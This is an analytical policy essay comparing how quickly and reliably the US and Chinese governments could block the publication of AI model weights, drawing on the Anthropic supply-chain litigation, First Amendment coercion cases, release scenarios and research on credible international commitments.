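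On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law at issue covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered training Claude to refuse certain tasks to be manipulation, whatever the motive. The majority also found no causal link between the ban and Anthropic's advocacy, because the department had kept doing business with the company through years of that advocacy and broke with it over a contract term. Judge Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions officials dislike.

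The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Congress may also act. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a forum post on the July hearing in California, mentions a defence bill that would forbid designating an American company for declining contract terms.

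In the meantime the ban works, because the government "only had to win once" to create risks for everyone who uses Claude in federal work, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) puts it. The ruling covers only Defense Department work, but some contractors may drop Anthropic's products altogether rather than figure out which uses the ban allows.

Anthropic did not give in to the pressure, although it told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The majority noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion. But in June the company obeyed Commerce's export order within hours. The demands were different, since the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to abandon a founding principle and Commerce wanted it to suspend a product. Even so, the contrast suggests that a rich developer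 will resist a threat to its government business more readily than a legal order, even a doubtful one.

The supply-chain label would also be poorly suited for use against a company that publishes weights. The D.C. Circuit relied partly on Anthropic's ability to train Claude and push updates, but the Pentagon could download published weights, then run and retrain its own copy without relying on the developer.

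### Where persuasion becomes coercion

The Constitution limits this kind of pressure when officials aim it at speech. In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it thought unsuitable for young people. The commission thanked the distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited them to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books and returned its copies. The commission could not ban books, but the Court ruled eight to one that this was an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

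All nine justices applied the same principle in NRA v. Vullo (2024). According to the National Rifle Association, the gun-rights group, New York's chief insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may argue, criticise and ask, but they may not say or do anything that a listener would reasonably take as a threat of punishment meant to suppress someone's speech. Courts consider the official's tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. An offer of leniency can count as a threat, even if, as in this case, some of the violations are real.

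Murthy v. Missouri, decided a month later, shows how hard such claims are to win. Two states and five social media users sued, claiming that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court threw the case out by six votes to three without deciding whether the officials had gone too far. The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had started doing so before many of the contacts. The plaintiffs had to show that a particular official pressed a particular platform about a particular topic, and that the platform suppressed their posts on that topic as a result. To get an order against future pressure, they also had to show that this was likely to happen again.

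### A call to a developer

Suppose an American start-up announces a release and receives a call from Washington. If a CAISI scientist goes through worrying test results with the founders and asks them to wait, the scientist is persuading them. If a Commerce official makes the same request and mentions the export licences that the company's investors need, the official is probably coercing them, provided the courts treat the weights as speech. Most real calls would fall between the two. After the blacklisting in February and the export order in June, a founder might take even a polite request as a threat, and a court would consider that context.

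The founders would at least know why they had waited, whereas the plaintiffs in Murthy could not prove why the platforms had restricted their posts. Researchers who had hoped to download the model would be in a much weaker position, because the Court in Murthy held that people cannot sue over speech they missed unless they have a concrete connection to the speaker.

Proving why the government acted is also difficult. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* explains that a company claiming retaliation has to show that its speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the punishment. Lin and the D.C. Circuit considered the same few weeks in early 2026 and reached opposite conclusions about why the Pentagon had acted. Anthropic could show them emails, public threats and a presidential post, far more evidence than a developer would have after one phone call. In a brief supporting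 Anthropic, the free-speech group FIRE (2026) argued more broadly that the First Amendment protects the company's design choices, including Claude's safeguards. If courts accept that, officials who press a developer to retrain a model before releasing it will also be putting pressure on protected speech.

Winning might not help a developer much either. A federal statute lets people sue state officials such as Vullo for damages, though she later won immunity because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. No such statute covers federal officials, and in Egbert v. Boule (2022) the Supreme Court refused to allow damages claims against them for First Amendment retaliation. A developer could ask a judge to forbid further pressure, but that would not help if it had already published after waiting a month.

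### A call to Hugging Face

Officials might find it easier to press the site that hosts the files than the developer. Hugging Face hosts well over a million models and would lose little by refusing one. It may know about a big release in advance, because it often prepares its software so that users can run the model on the first day. It could also remove a model under its own content rules without citing government pressure.

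Bantam Books is a close precedent for such a call. The commission wrote to the distributors, but the Court let the publishers sue because the commission's target was their books. A developer whose model disappeared from Hugging Face after an official's call could sue on the same theory. As in Murthy, it would have to show that the government caused the removal, and Hugging Face might say that it had applied its own rules. Officials sometimes provide that evidence themselves. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, and Attorney General Pam Bondi publicly took credit for demanding it. The app's developer sued that December.

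Pressing a host is less effective than pressing Apple. Most iPhone users can get apps only from Apple, but a developer can put weights on its own website or on ModelScope, or share them as a torrent, where downloaders pass pieces of the file to one another. The French developer Mistral announced a major model in December 2023 by posting little more than a torrent link. If Hugging Face refused a model, the developer could still publish it the same day, though the release might be slower and less convenient, which would put off casual users.

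### Which developers would wait

Informal pressure has worked best on a few large companies with hosted products. Ramkumar expected the review to matter mainly to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell to the government, fear the same accidents as officials do, and don't want to give away their best models anyway. Any of them can wait a few weeks to release a model. The summer's cybersecurity incidents made the request easier to accept, because the companies had just seen what their models could do.

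Of the large publishers of open weights, Nvidia has the most to lose by defying Washington, because it needs the Commerce Department's permission to sell its best chips in many countries. In August 2025 it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for licences, though no law required this. Nvidia would probably agree if a Commerce official asked it to hold back a Nemotron model, but its chief executive has campaigned for open models and could complain directly to the president.

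A start-up whose business is open release may have more reason to resist. Reflection AI, which builds open models, pitched the administration in 2026 on a new framework for them, so it has some interest in staying on good terms with officials. But if it withheld its main model for long, it would have little to offer customers or investors. It may also have no federal contracts to lose. The administration would be asking it to give up its business while publicly praising American open models, and Reflection could cite that praise in court.

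Universities are harder to predict. They depend on federal grants, and in 2025 the administration froze grants to several of them over unrelated disputes. Columbia settled for more than $200 million, while Harvard sued and won in a district court that September. If the administration called a university about a model, the university might tell its laboratory to wait, but controlling every researcher would be more difficult because academics make their careers by publishing.

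Pressure without a law behind it works worst on a developer that is ready to sue. Anthropic defied the Pentagon, kept growing, and won at least one case. In its request for a rehearing, it argued that the D.C. Circuit's decision leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). If the full court agrees, the next developer will have even less reason to give in.

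### What a company's word is worth to Beijing

Washington could try to turn this kind of cooperation into a promise to Beijing by announcing that American developers had agreed not to publish weights above a release threshold. Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt it. A company that had agreed voluntarily could legally change its mind after a new chief executive arrived or a competitor published something better, and companies that had never agreed would remain free to publish.

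The administration could threaten to blacklist any developer that broke a promise not to publish its weights, but telling Beijing so openly would give the developer the evidence of coercion that the plaintiffs in Murthy lacked. If officials kept the pressure private, Beijing would have nothing to check. Commerce has not published most of the terms on which it let Anthropic restore its models in June, so Chinese officials can't tell what the company promised or for how long. They have also seen how quickly Commerce dropped its licence requirement.

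A voluntary promise would also change almost nothing for the leading American companies at present, since they already keep their best models closed. In exchange, Beijing would be asked to restrain Chinese companies that do publish theirs. The promise would matter only if one of the American companies later wanted to publish. Meta is the obvious candidate, because it might return to open flagships if its closed ones sold badly. It would then have a commercial reason to withdraw, and Washington would have no law to stop it.

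## Which government could stop a given release sooner and more surely?

Which government could stop a release sooner and more surely depends on who wants the weights published and whether the model crosses a threshold. This section therefore compares three invented releases, all in December 2026. Each is set once in Hangzhou, home to Alibaba and DeepSeek, and once in California, home to most of the leading American developers. Where a company plans the release, it announces the upload ten days ahead, about the notice Moonshot gave for Kimi K3. Neither government is known to have ordered a developer to withhold weights, so the estimates of how long an order would take are rough and based on what each government has done in other cases.

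### A large firm with a very large model

In this case a big company has trained a model with 2×10^26 operations, twice the computing threshold in China's draft catalogue. ChinaTalk's October figures imply that the run is about ten times the largest behind any released Chinese model, so officials in Beijing would probably hear of it long before the announcement.

The company would have to register the release under the October announcement, which the commerce ministry issued through its security and control bureau (商务部, 2026), but registration gives the bureau no veto. Officials would need another power to forbid the upload in writing. The Foreign Trade Law has long allowed the ministry, with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet, to temporarily restrict or ban the export of a specific technology that is not in the catalogue. The ministry seems to have used much the same route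 in October. In answers to the press reprinted by IT之家, it cited Articles 18 and 20 of the law for the registration duty and said it had acted "with approval".

That duty took effect on the day of the announcement, so a written ban could apply immediately, and most of the delay would come from getting it approved. The best precedent is from 2020, when the ministry published an amended catalogue on 28 August, three weeks after President Trump's order against ByteDance, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. A ban on a single model might take one to three weeks, which could be too slow. Officials would therefore phone the company first, and it would probably agree within a day or two to hold the release.

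The company could challenge a written ban by asking the ministry to reconsider and then going to a Beijing court or the State Council, but the ban would normally stay in force meanwhile. If the company published anyway, the fine might be trivial, because the regulations behind the catalogue set fines at one to five times the illegal income and a free download earns almost none. Criminal charges would be a much greater threat, as would losing the goodwill of officials who control its listings, chatbot and executives' passports.

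In California, the Commerce Secretary would act, probably with an is-informed letter like the one Anthropic received in June. Officials could send it within one to three days, and a large company would probably obey at first. Anthropic had its own reasons to avoid a fight. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares on 1 June, eleven days before the letter, and was considering a listing as early as October. Ant was also about to list when Chinese regulators summoned Jack Ma.

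The difference would show in the following weeks. The letter would probably not cover an upload, because published information is exempt. Commerce would have to change that exemption to issue a legally sounder order. Officials could start from the existing entry for closed weights, but after the false start in March, two to six months still seems a realistic estimate for the change. A court could act sooner. Judge Lin blocked parts of the Pentagon's action against Anthropic less than four weeks after the formal designation, and a developer with a simple argument that it has a right to publish might get an emergency court order in one or two weeks.

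### A capable model just below the thresholds

Now suppose the company used 9×10^25 operations and 1.9 trillion parameters, and the model's hacking scores are just under the draft's benchmarks. The only test left in the Chinese draft is the global top-ten ranking, which a same-day release avoids, so the company could reasonably decide that it doesn't have to register.

The October announcement lets the ministry issue notices requiring registration in further cases, but as worded this power covers new kinds of transfer, such as a share swap, and not technologies missing from the list. Officials might try an older entry instead. According to Clifford Chance, the catalogue has restricted "artificial intelligence interactive interface technology" since August 2020, and a chatbot could be said to fit that description. But Chinese companies have since published the weights of many chat models without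 public objection from the ministry, so using the entry to stop a release would mean reinterpreting it.

A temporary ban would be more straightforward, but officials would first have to agree that a model allowed under their own thresholds was dangerous, which might add a week or more. The company would also have a better case to make in private, because companies helped write those thresholds. Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's account, quoted two Dacheng lawyers who took part in the drafting as saying that officials had kept adjusting the AI entries as the industry changed and had accepted many of the companies' suggestions. A polite request from Beijing would probably still be enough, though a founder might ask for something in return.

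Thresholds matter much less to Commerce. It could write to this developer as quickly as to the larger one, but its legal position would be equally weak. A durable rule would take longer, perhaps three to nine months, because officials would have to invent a new test for dangerous models. To defend it in court, they would also need evidence of what the model can do.

The assumption of ten days' notice favors both governments, since neither developer has to give any. If a developer uploaded the files unannounced, its government would learn of the release when everyone else did, unless an investor or employee had told it beforehand. Beijing has more such contacts inside companies than Washington does.

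### An employee acting alone

In the last case, an engineer posts the weights against the company's wishes. No official in either country could get an order before the upload finished, so either government could only punish the engineer and slow the spread afterward.

In Hangzhou, the company would call the police. Stealing trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison in serious cases, and police can hold a suspect for up to 37 days before prosecutors must approve an arrest. The CAC could have the files removed from ModelScope within hours, but not from Hugging Face.

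In California the company itself could go to court. A federal judge in a trade-secrets case can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, normally for up to 14 days, and has power over American sites such as Hugging Face. The Californian company therefore has a better chance than the Chinese one of getting the original files taken down. The FBI could open a criminal case at the same time.

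The First Amendment, which would be Washington's main problem with a willing developer, matters much less here. In 2003 the California Supreme Court held in DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner that a judge may stop someone from posting a trade secret without violating the right to free speech. The group that licensed DVD copy protection had brought the case over DeCSS, a program for unlocking DVDs. But the following year an appeals court cancelled the order against Andrew Bunner because the program had already spread so widely that the record no longer showed a secret to protect, and leaked weights could spread that widely in a day.

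Heavier pressure on employees may deter more leaks in China, though nobody has measured this. Both governments depend mainly on the company's own security to prevent leaks. According to US prosecutors, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023, and Google did not find out until December 2023. A company that wanted to release its weights could also stage a leak and blame a former employee.

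### The results side by side

| Release | Who would act | Instrument | Time to an order (estimates) | Route of appeal | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large model, Hangzhou | Commerce ministry, with State Council approval for a ban | Private request, then a temporary export ban | Request: 1–2 days. Binding ban: 1–3 weeks | The ministry, then a Beijing court or the State Council | Possible charges, and pressure on the whole business |
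| Very large model, California | Commerce Secretary | Is-informed letter, then a new rule | Letter of doubtful force: 1–3 days. Rule: 2–6 months | Federal court | Weights go out, and a prosecution might fail |
| Model below the thresholds, Hangzhou | Commerce ministry, with State Council approval for a ban | Private request, then a temporary export ban | Request: 1–2 days. Binding ban: 2–4 weeks | The ministry, then a Beijing court or the State Council | Before a ban, no clear offence, but the same informal pressure |
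| Model below the thresholds, California | Commerce Secretary | Is-informed letter, then a new rule | Letter of doubtful force: 1–3 days. Rule: 3–9 months | Federal court | Weights go out, and a prosecution might fail |
| Employee's upload, Hangzhou | Police, once the company reports it | Detention, and removal from Chinese sites | About 1 day, after the upload | Prosecutors' review, then trial | Prison for the employee, while copies stay online |
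| Employee's upload, California | Federal judge, at the company's request | Restraining order, perhaps criminal charges | 1–3 days, after the upload | Court hearing within about 14 days, then the Ninth Circuit | Contempt of court or prison, while copies stay online |

### Can Beijing, and can't Washington?

In 2026, Washington took two hosted models offline within hours of sending a letter. Beijing has issued no comparable public order to an AI laboratory, and it proposes to let restricted models be released openly almost automatically. This record does not fit well with the common claim that Beijing could stop a release sooner and more surely. If the developer is willing to wait, the two governments are about equally fast, since each needs only a day or two to make a request that a large company will respect.

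If the developer resists, Beijing has a clear advantage. American companies often comply while objecting publicly. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request but said it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). American companies can also sue the government or lobby Congress, and Washington has to assume that a determined one will. Chinese companies seem to object while officials are still drafting a rule, and they have little hope of winning in court once the leadership has decided.

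Beijing's orders also tend to last longer. President Biden revoked Trump's 2020 order on ByteDance in June 2021, but the algorithm entries that China added in response stayed in its catalogue. The June 2026 licence requirement for Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. It led Anthropic to promise to cooperate on future releases and, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), to tell the government of any malicious activity, but no other company made those promises.

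If a large company and its lawyers were determined to release a model's weights, Beijing would probably prevent the release, while Washington would probably only delay it. A cooperative firm would stop in either country, and neither government would prevent a leak.

### What neither government has tried

The evidence is thin because nobody has seen either government try to stop a developer from publishing a top model. In the United States, this is usually explained by the leading companies not having tried to publish their best weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google fit that explanation in 2026, but in July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, then its strongest model and close to the best closed ones. A week later an agency of the Commerce Department advised against restricting open weights for the time being. Washington therefore had one chance to object and chose not to, though models were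 much less able to attack computers then than they are now. Webster wrote in Transpacifica that the controls on Anthropic suggested the government might limit a frontier open release today, but added "who knows".

Reporting up to early December 2026 contains no case of a Chinese laboratory openly refusing an instruction to hold back weights. It contains no confirmed instruction either, so the lack of refusals is little evidence of whether a company would obey. A refusal would also be hard to see from outside. State media reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered "smoothly", but would have had no reason to report it if another company had argued. A founder who disagreed might also delay, release a weaker version, or move staff abroad as Manus did, without openly refusing.

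Beijing's record with Ant and Alibaba is still good evidence that it would win an open confrontation with a developer. Washington has no similar record of making a defiant company keep information private. Its best-known attempt, to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, failed in the Supreme Court 15 days after the government first sued.

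## Are promises from democracies or from autocracies easier to believe?

Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed that neither would let its developers publish weights above a release threshold. Each government would have to believe that the other would keep blocking releases for years, even when the other could gain from allowing one. Beijing's tighter control over its companies would not by itself make its promise believable, because officials who can tell a company to wait can also tell it to go ahead. Political scientists and economists have long argued about which governments can make a credible commitment, meaning a promise that others believe because the government would be harmed by breaking it or could not break it. They have mostly studied loans, alliances and threats of war, which differ in important ways from a promise to regulate companies.

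### The value of tied hands

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a negotiator can gain strength by giving up freedom of choice. In his example, a buyer would pay $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows the seller the contract. The seller then has to take the lower price or lose the sale.

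A company benefits from being open to lawsuits, because nobody would lend to a company that couldn't be sued. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his victim. The victim would gladly promise to keep quiet, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding. Washington and Beijing are in much the same position, since neither can take the other to court over a published model. They can at least bargain over something observable, which Schelling thought a promise needed. Anyone can see that weights have appeared on Hugging Face, although the harm has been done by then.

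*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) uses the English Crown's debts to illustrate how a powerful king could still fail to make lenders trust him. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. At the end of the year he paid the interest but demanded that the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, cut the rate to 8% in 1624 and repaid the lenders only in 1628.

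After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of his agreements, and Parliament represented people with money to lend. The courts also became independent of him. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to between 6% and 8% by the end of the decade. Lenders probably offered so much more money at lower rates because they expected the government to repay them. However, Parliament had also voted new taxes to cover the interest, which would have reassured lenders under any constitution, and one country's history can't prove that limits on a ruler make a government's promises easier to believe.

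A ruler can also earn trust by keeping his word for years. North and Weingast found that this very rarely worked, because a king who feared losing his throne in a war cared little about being able to borrow again.

### Won't comply, or can't?

A government may also break a promise that it wanted to keep. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes each national leader as negotiating at two tables, one with foreign counterparts and one with legislators, agencies and interest groups at home. A deal needs approval at both. He calls the range of deals that enough people at home would accept the "win-set", and the smaller it is, the less likely the two sides are to reach a deal.

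Putnam counts any domestic decision that a deal needs as ratification, even without a vote. If a debtor government promises the International Monetary Fund that it will cut spending but unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed. An American promise on weights would need Congress's consent if it required a new law, and the courts' consent if a developer sued. A Chinese promise would need the central leadership's support and enough cooperation from ministries and developers to carry it out.

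Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, when a government breaks a promise it could keep, from involuntary defection, when it cannot deliver at home. The United States defected involuntarily after the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, when Congress refused to approve American negotiators' agreement to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price. Japan also defected involuntarily when its prime minister, Eisaku Sato, failed to deliver on a promise to President Nixon about textile exports.

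In a bargain over weights, the main risk with Beijing is voluntary defection. It could probably stop Moonshot or DeepSeek from publishing if its leaders agreed to, so its partner would mostly worry that they might change their minds. The main risk with Washington is involuntary defection, because even if an administration wanted to stop a release, a judge might suspend its order or Congress might not pass the law it needed.

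There are exceptions on both sides. An engineer who leaked a flagship model would make either government break its promise unwillingly, and a new American president could deliberately drop a predecessor's promise, as Trump did with Biden's reporting order for large models. But the general pattern affects how each side would interpret a breach. If a court struck down an American order, Beijing could read the court's opinion. If a Chinese flagship model leaked, Washington might well refuse to believe it was a leak, because Beijing has a strong reputation for controlling its companies.

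### The case for democracies

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) gives the best-known argument for trusting democracies more. In Fearon's model, two governments in a public dispute keep deciding whether to fight, give way or raise the stakes. A leader who gives way is punished at home, and this punishment, called an audience cost, grows the longer the confrontation lasts. A bluffing leader therefore has a reason to give up early, so the longer a leader carries on in public, the more reason the rival has to believe the threat. Fearon expected this to help democracies because a president can't control whether voters punish him for backing down, while a dictator has more control over whether he stays in office.

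The political scientist Lisa Martin extended the argument from threats to cooperation in *Democratic Commitments* (2000). She argued that a promise is more believable when the legislature helps to shape the agreement, since its members have already raised their objections and are more likely to pass the laws the agreement needs. Some of her evidence comes from the European Union, whose member states promise to write common rules into their own law. Denmark, whose parliament supervised its ministers closely during negotiations in Brussels, had one of the best records of putting those rules into law. These promises are closer to a promise to enforce a release threshold than threats of war or promises to repay debt are, because they committed governments to regulate their own companies.

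In *Reliable Partners* (2003), Charles Lipson gave several reasons why democracies make better parties to an agreement. Outsiders can watch their politics and see a change of policy coming, new governments usually inherit their predecessors' commitments, and leaders who break promises may lose votes. Lipson was explaining why democracies so rarely fight one another. He thought the advantage was greatest when both sides had it, but at most one side would have it in a bargain between Washington and Beijing.

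### The case against

Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, objected that most autocrats are also accountable to somebody. Any leader can face audience costs if an influential group can and will work together to punish him, its members disapprove of backing down, and foreigners can see that punishment is possible. Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after securing the support of the KGB, which he did not control, and nearly all of those officials kept their positions. Argentina's military junta ousted three of its leaders between 1976 and 1983. In her statistical tests on military disputes, democracies were no better than most autocracies at showing that they meant their threats. The exceptions were personalist regimes, where the leader controls the security services and appointments, some monarchies, and unstable or very new governments.

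Whether Xi Jinping's China has such an elite audience is a matter of judgement. He abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, and in 2024 the party expelled two of his former defence ministers. Officials whose careers depend on one man have little reason to punish him for breaking his word to Washington. Even if Weeks's first two conditions held, the third would probably fail, because foreigners would have trouble seeing that officials could remove him.

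In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) doubted that even democratic leaders suffer much for making empty threats. They reviewed international crises since 1945 and found no clear case in which a public that had opposed military action then punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat. The closest to a clean test was Suez in 1956, when Britain and France gave Egypt an ultimatum, landed troops and then halted within days under American financial pressure. Approval of both governments stayed roughly constant. Most voters cared much more about whether the policy was sensible than whether it matched what the leader had said.

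Snyder and Borghard also found that leaders keep their threats vague and can often escape embarrassment by saying that circumstances have changed. A president could easily use the same excuse with weights by saying that a new Chinese model had made the old threshold pointless, and few voters would be able to disagree. Their fourth objection is that authoritarian governments don't understand audience costs in the way the theory requires. Even if the costs were real, a Chinese official who did not expect American voters to punish a president for breaking a promise would have no extra reason to believe it.

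In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser showed that earlier studies had not really tested whether democracies' threats work better, because the standard datasets of military disputes include many episodes in which nobody made an explicit threat. When they examined 210 demands backed by threats of force between 1918 and 2001, they found no reliable democratic advantage.

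### What the alliance records show

Alliances are a better guide than threats, because an ally makes a promise and may later have to make sacrifices to keep it. Kurt Gaubatz (1996) found that alliances between democracies tended to last longer than others between 1816 and 1965. In *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation* (1999), Brett Ashley Leeds compared how pairs of countries behaved towards each other from 1953 to 1978. Pairs of democracies cooperated most, and mixed pairs of a democracy and an autocracy cooperated least. She reasoned that democratic leaders are better at committing themselves, while autocrats are better at adjusting when conditions change, so the two find it harder to cooperate with each other. Washington and Beijing are a mixed pair, but most mixed pairs in those decades were on opposite sides of the Cold War, which might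 account for much of the result.

Leeds and two colleagues found in 2000 that allies had kept their wartime promises about three-quarters of the time between 1816 and 1944. Her later work found that democracies were less likely than other states to break them. But Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch found in 2004 that democracies were less likely than other states to help their allies in war. They attributed this to the policy changes that elections bring.

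A 2009 study by Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel helps reconcile these findings. It examined what happened to alliances from 1919 to 1989 when a new leader came to power with a different group of supporters. Such changes made autocracies more likely to abandon an alliance but had little effect in democracies, where legislatures, courts and officials outlast the leader. By that account, Beijing's promise would be less reliable after Xi leaves office. The finding about democracies may no longer hold for the United States, because the data end before the two parties had moved so far apart, and Washington has reversed its AI policies quickly when the presidency changed hands.

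These records also have a bias that statistics can't easily remove. Governments sign the alliances they expect to honour, so a high rate of compliance partly reflects how careful they are about what they promise. Also, a government honours an alliance by sending its own army, which has to obey, whereas to keep a promise about a release threshold it would have to restrain a private company that may want to release the weights anyway.

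### What the survey experiments show

Michael Tomz avoided the problem of leaders choosing their threats by inventing the threats himself. For *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), he asked more than 1,000 American adults about an imaginary crisis in which one country invades its neighbour. Some read that the president stayed out, and others that he threatened to push the invader back and then did nothing. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher in the second story, although the neighbour's fate was the same. The gap was larger among politically active people and when the president had escalated further before backing down.

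A leader may still have little control over the size of this penalty. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that in Tomz's data the penalty rose when the president backed down after fighting had begun, but that displays of force before any fighting did not clearly add to it. If moving warships doesn't raise the penalty, a speech about model weights seems unlikely to. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger (2016) repeated Tomz's experiment with an extra comparison and found that some respondents had punished the president for making a threat at all, so the original experiment probably overstated how much people dislike inconsistency.

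Later experimenters reversed the scenario by having the president promise to stay out of a war and then join it. Respondents punished the president for breaking that promise too, but less than for making an empty threat. This scenario is closer to a promise of restraint, but it still concerns war, which voters notice.

Stephen Chaudoin's *Promises or Policies?* (2014) is more relevant to a release threshold because it deals with regulation. He told some respondents that a trade restriction would break an international agreement. This bothered people without strong views on trade, but those with strong views on either side hardly reacted. The people who care most about open weights, such as developers, researchers and security officials, already have strong views, so Chaudoin's result suggests that a broken promise would change few of their minds. Other people might object, but they would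 first have to hear about the breach.

Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe (2019) ran two similar experiments in China about territorial disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, so Chinese leaders may face something like audience costs. But respondents also approved of tough, vague talk even when no action followed, and they were more forgiving when the government justified restraint by pointing to future success. Because the experiments concerned pride over territory, they offer little evidence on whether anyone in China would object if the government let a company publish a model after promising Washington to prevent this. Chinese respondents may also be reluctant to criticise their government to a pollster.

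Researchers in the two literatures still disagree. Studies from the 1990s, including Partell and Palmer's *Audience costs and interstate crises*, found support for Fearon's predictions in data on military disputes. Weeks and then Downes and Sechser showed that the results depended heavily on how scholars sorted the data. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (2018) still treated the existence of audience costs as an open debate. Researchers who do find them mostly find them in heavily publicized crises.

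### Who would want the promise kept?

Parliament made the Crown's promises believable because the lenders who stood to lose had seats in it and could go to court. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, refined the argument by showing that giving more people the power to block a change makes a government more credible only under some arrangements of political interests. It does not help if those people would rather see the promise broken.

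An American promise to restrict the release of weights has a credibility problem, because the Chinese government, which would lose from a breach, has no votes in Congress and no standing in American courts to demand that Washington restrain a start-up. Developers can go to court, but they would be suing to publish. American checks on government are very good at preventing officials from acting against a company, but a release threshold requires officials to keep acting, and courts rarely force them to. In Heckler v. Chaney (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges will normally not review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule. The AI Diffusion Rule, for example, is still on the books but unenforced.

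Americans who fear powerful open models, including some in Congress and the security agencies, could partly take the place of Parliament's lenders by holding hearings, withholding funds or embarrassing an administration that ignored violations. Closed developers such as Anthropic would also have a commercial reason to complain, since they lose customers to free models. Beijing might find these companies' self-interest more reassuring than American public opinion.

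China has fewer people who could play this part. Its security officials have influence and may dislike powerful open releases, but they can't sue the commerce ministry or publicly accuse the leadership of breaking its word. Companies that want to publish can't sue with much hope either, so a Chinese ban is effective while it lasts, but the leadership can end it whenever it wants.

### Hard to give and hard to withdraw

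The checks that could make an American promise last also make it hard to make. A law limiting the publication of weights would have to pass both houses of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and then survive a First Amendment challenge. A president who wanted to repeal it would need the same majorities. He could still neglect to enforce it, but a developer that published weights illegally would risk prosecution under the next president, and most company lawyers would advise against publishing. Congress has not passed such a law, so for now Washington can't offer the kind of promise that democratic theorists recommend.

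An administration today can offer only its own policy, which has little of a democracy's supposed reliability. No legislature took part in Commerce's June order to Anthropic, and foreign governments learned its terms from a press leak. Lipson's arguments about open politics and inherited commitments don't apply to a promise that one official can make and drop within weeks. Such a promise depends on official discretion, as an autocracy's does, and a court might also overturn it.

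Martin's argument about legislatures suggests that Washington has an advantage in bargaining. A negotiator constrained by Congress can credibly refuse to concede more, as Schelling noted of American trade and aid talks. American officials could tell Beijing that the First Amendment rules out a low threshold and ask it to accept a high one. But Beijing would have trouble telling whether the constitutional limit was real, and might suspect that Washington had chosen to be constrained. Putnam reports a better example from the 1978 Bonn economic summit, where President Carter promised to decontrol American oil prices. His team worked to convince the other governments that Congress and public opinion limited what he could promise, but that he could deliver what he did promise. Carter kept his promise, even though Germany and Japan had carried out their parts of the deal more than six months earlier.

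Beijing could make its promise much faster than Washington because its commerce ministry doesn't need a legislature's approval. The ministry could impose a release threshold as quickly as it imposed the October registration duty. It could reverse itself just as quickly, by granting an automatic licence or by privately telling one company that nobody would object, and foreigners would learn of the change when the weights appeared. When Washington abandons a rule, lawsuits, hearings and leaks usually start months earlier, so Beijing would have some time to prepare or to hold back its own concessions. This warning may be the most useful thing a democracy's openness offers a rival, and it doesn't depend on audience costs, the domestic penalty leaders face for breaking a promise.

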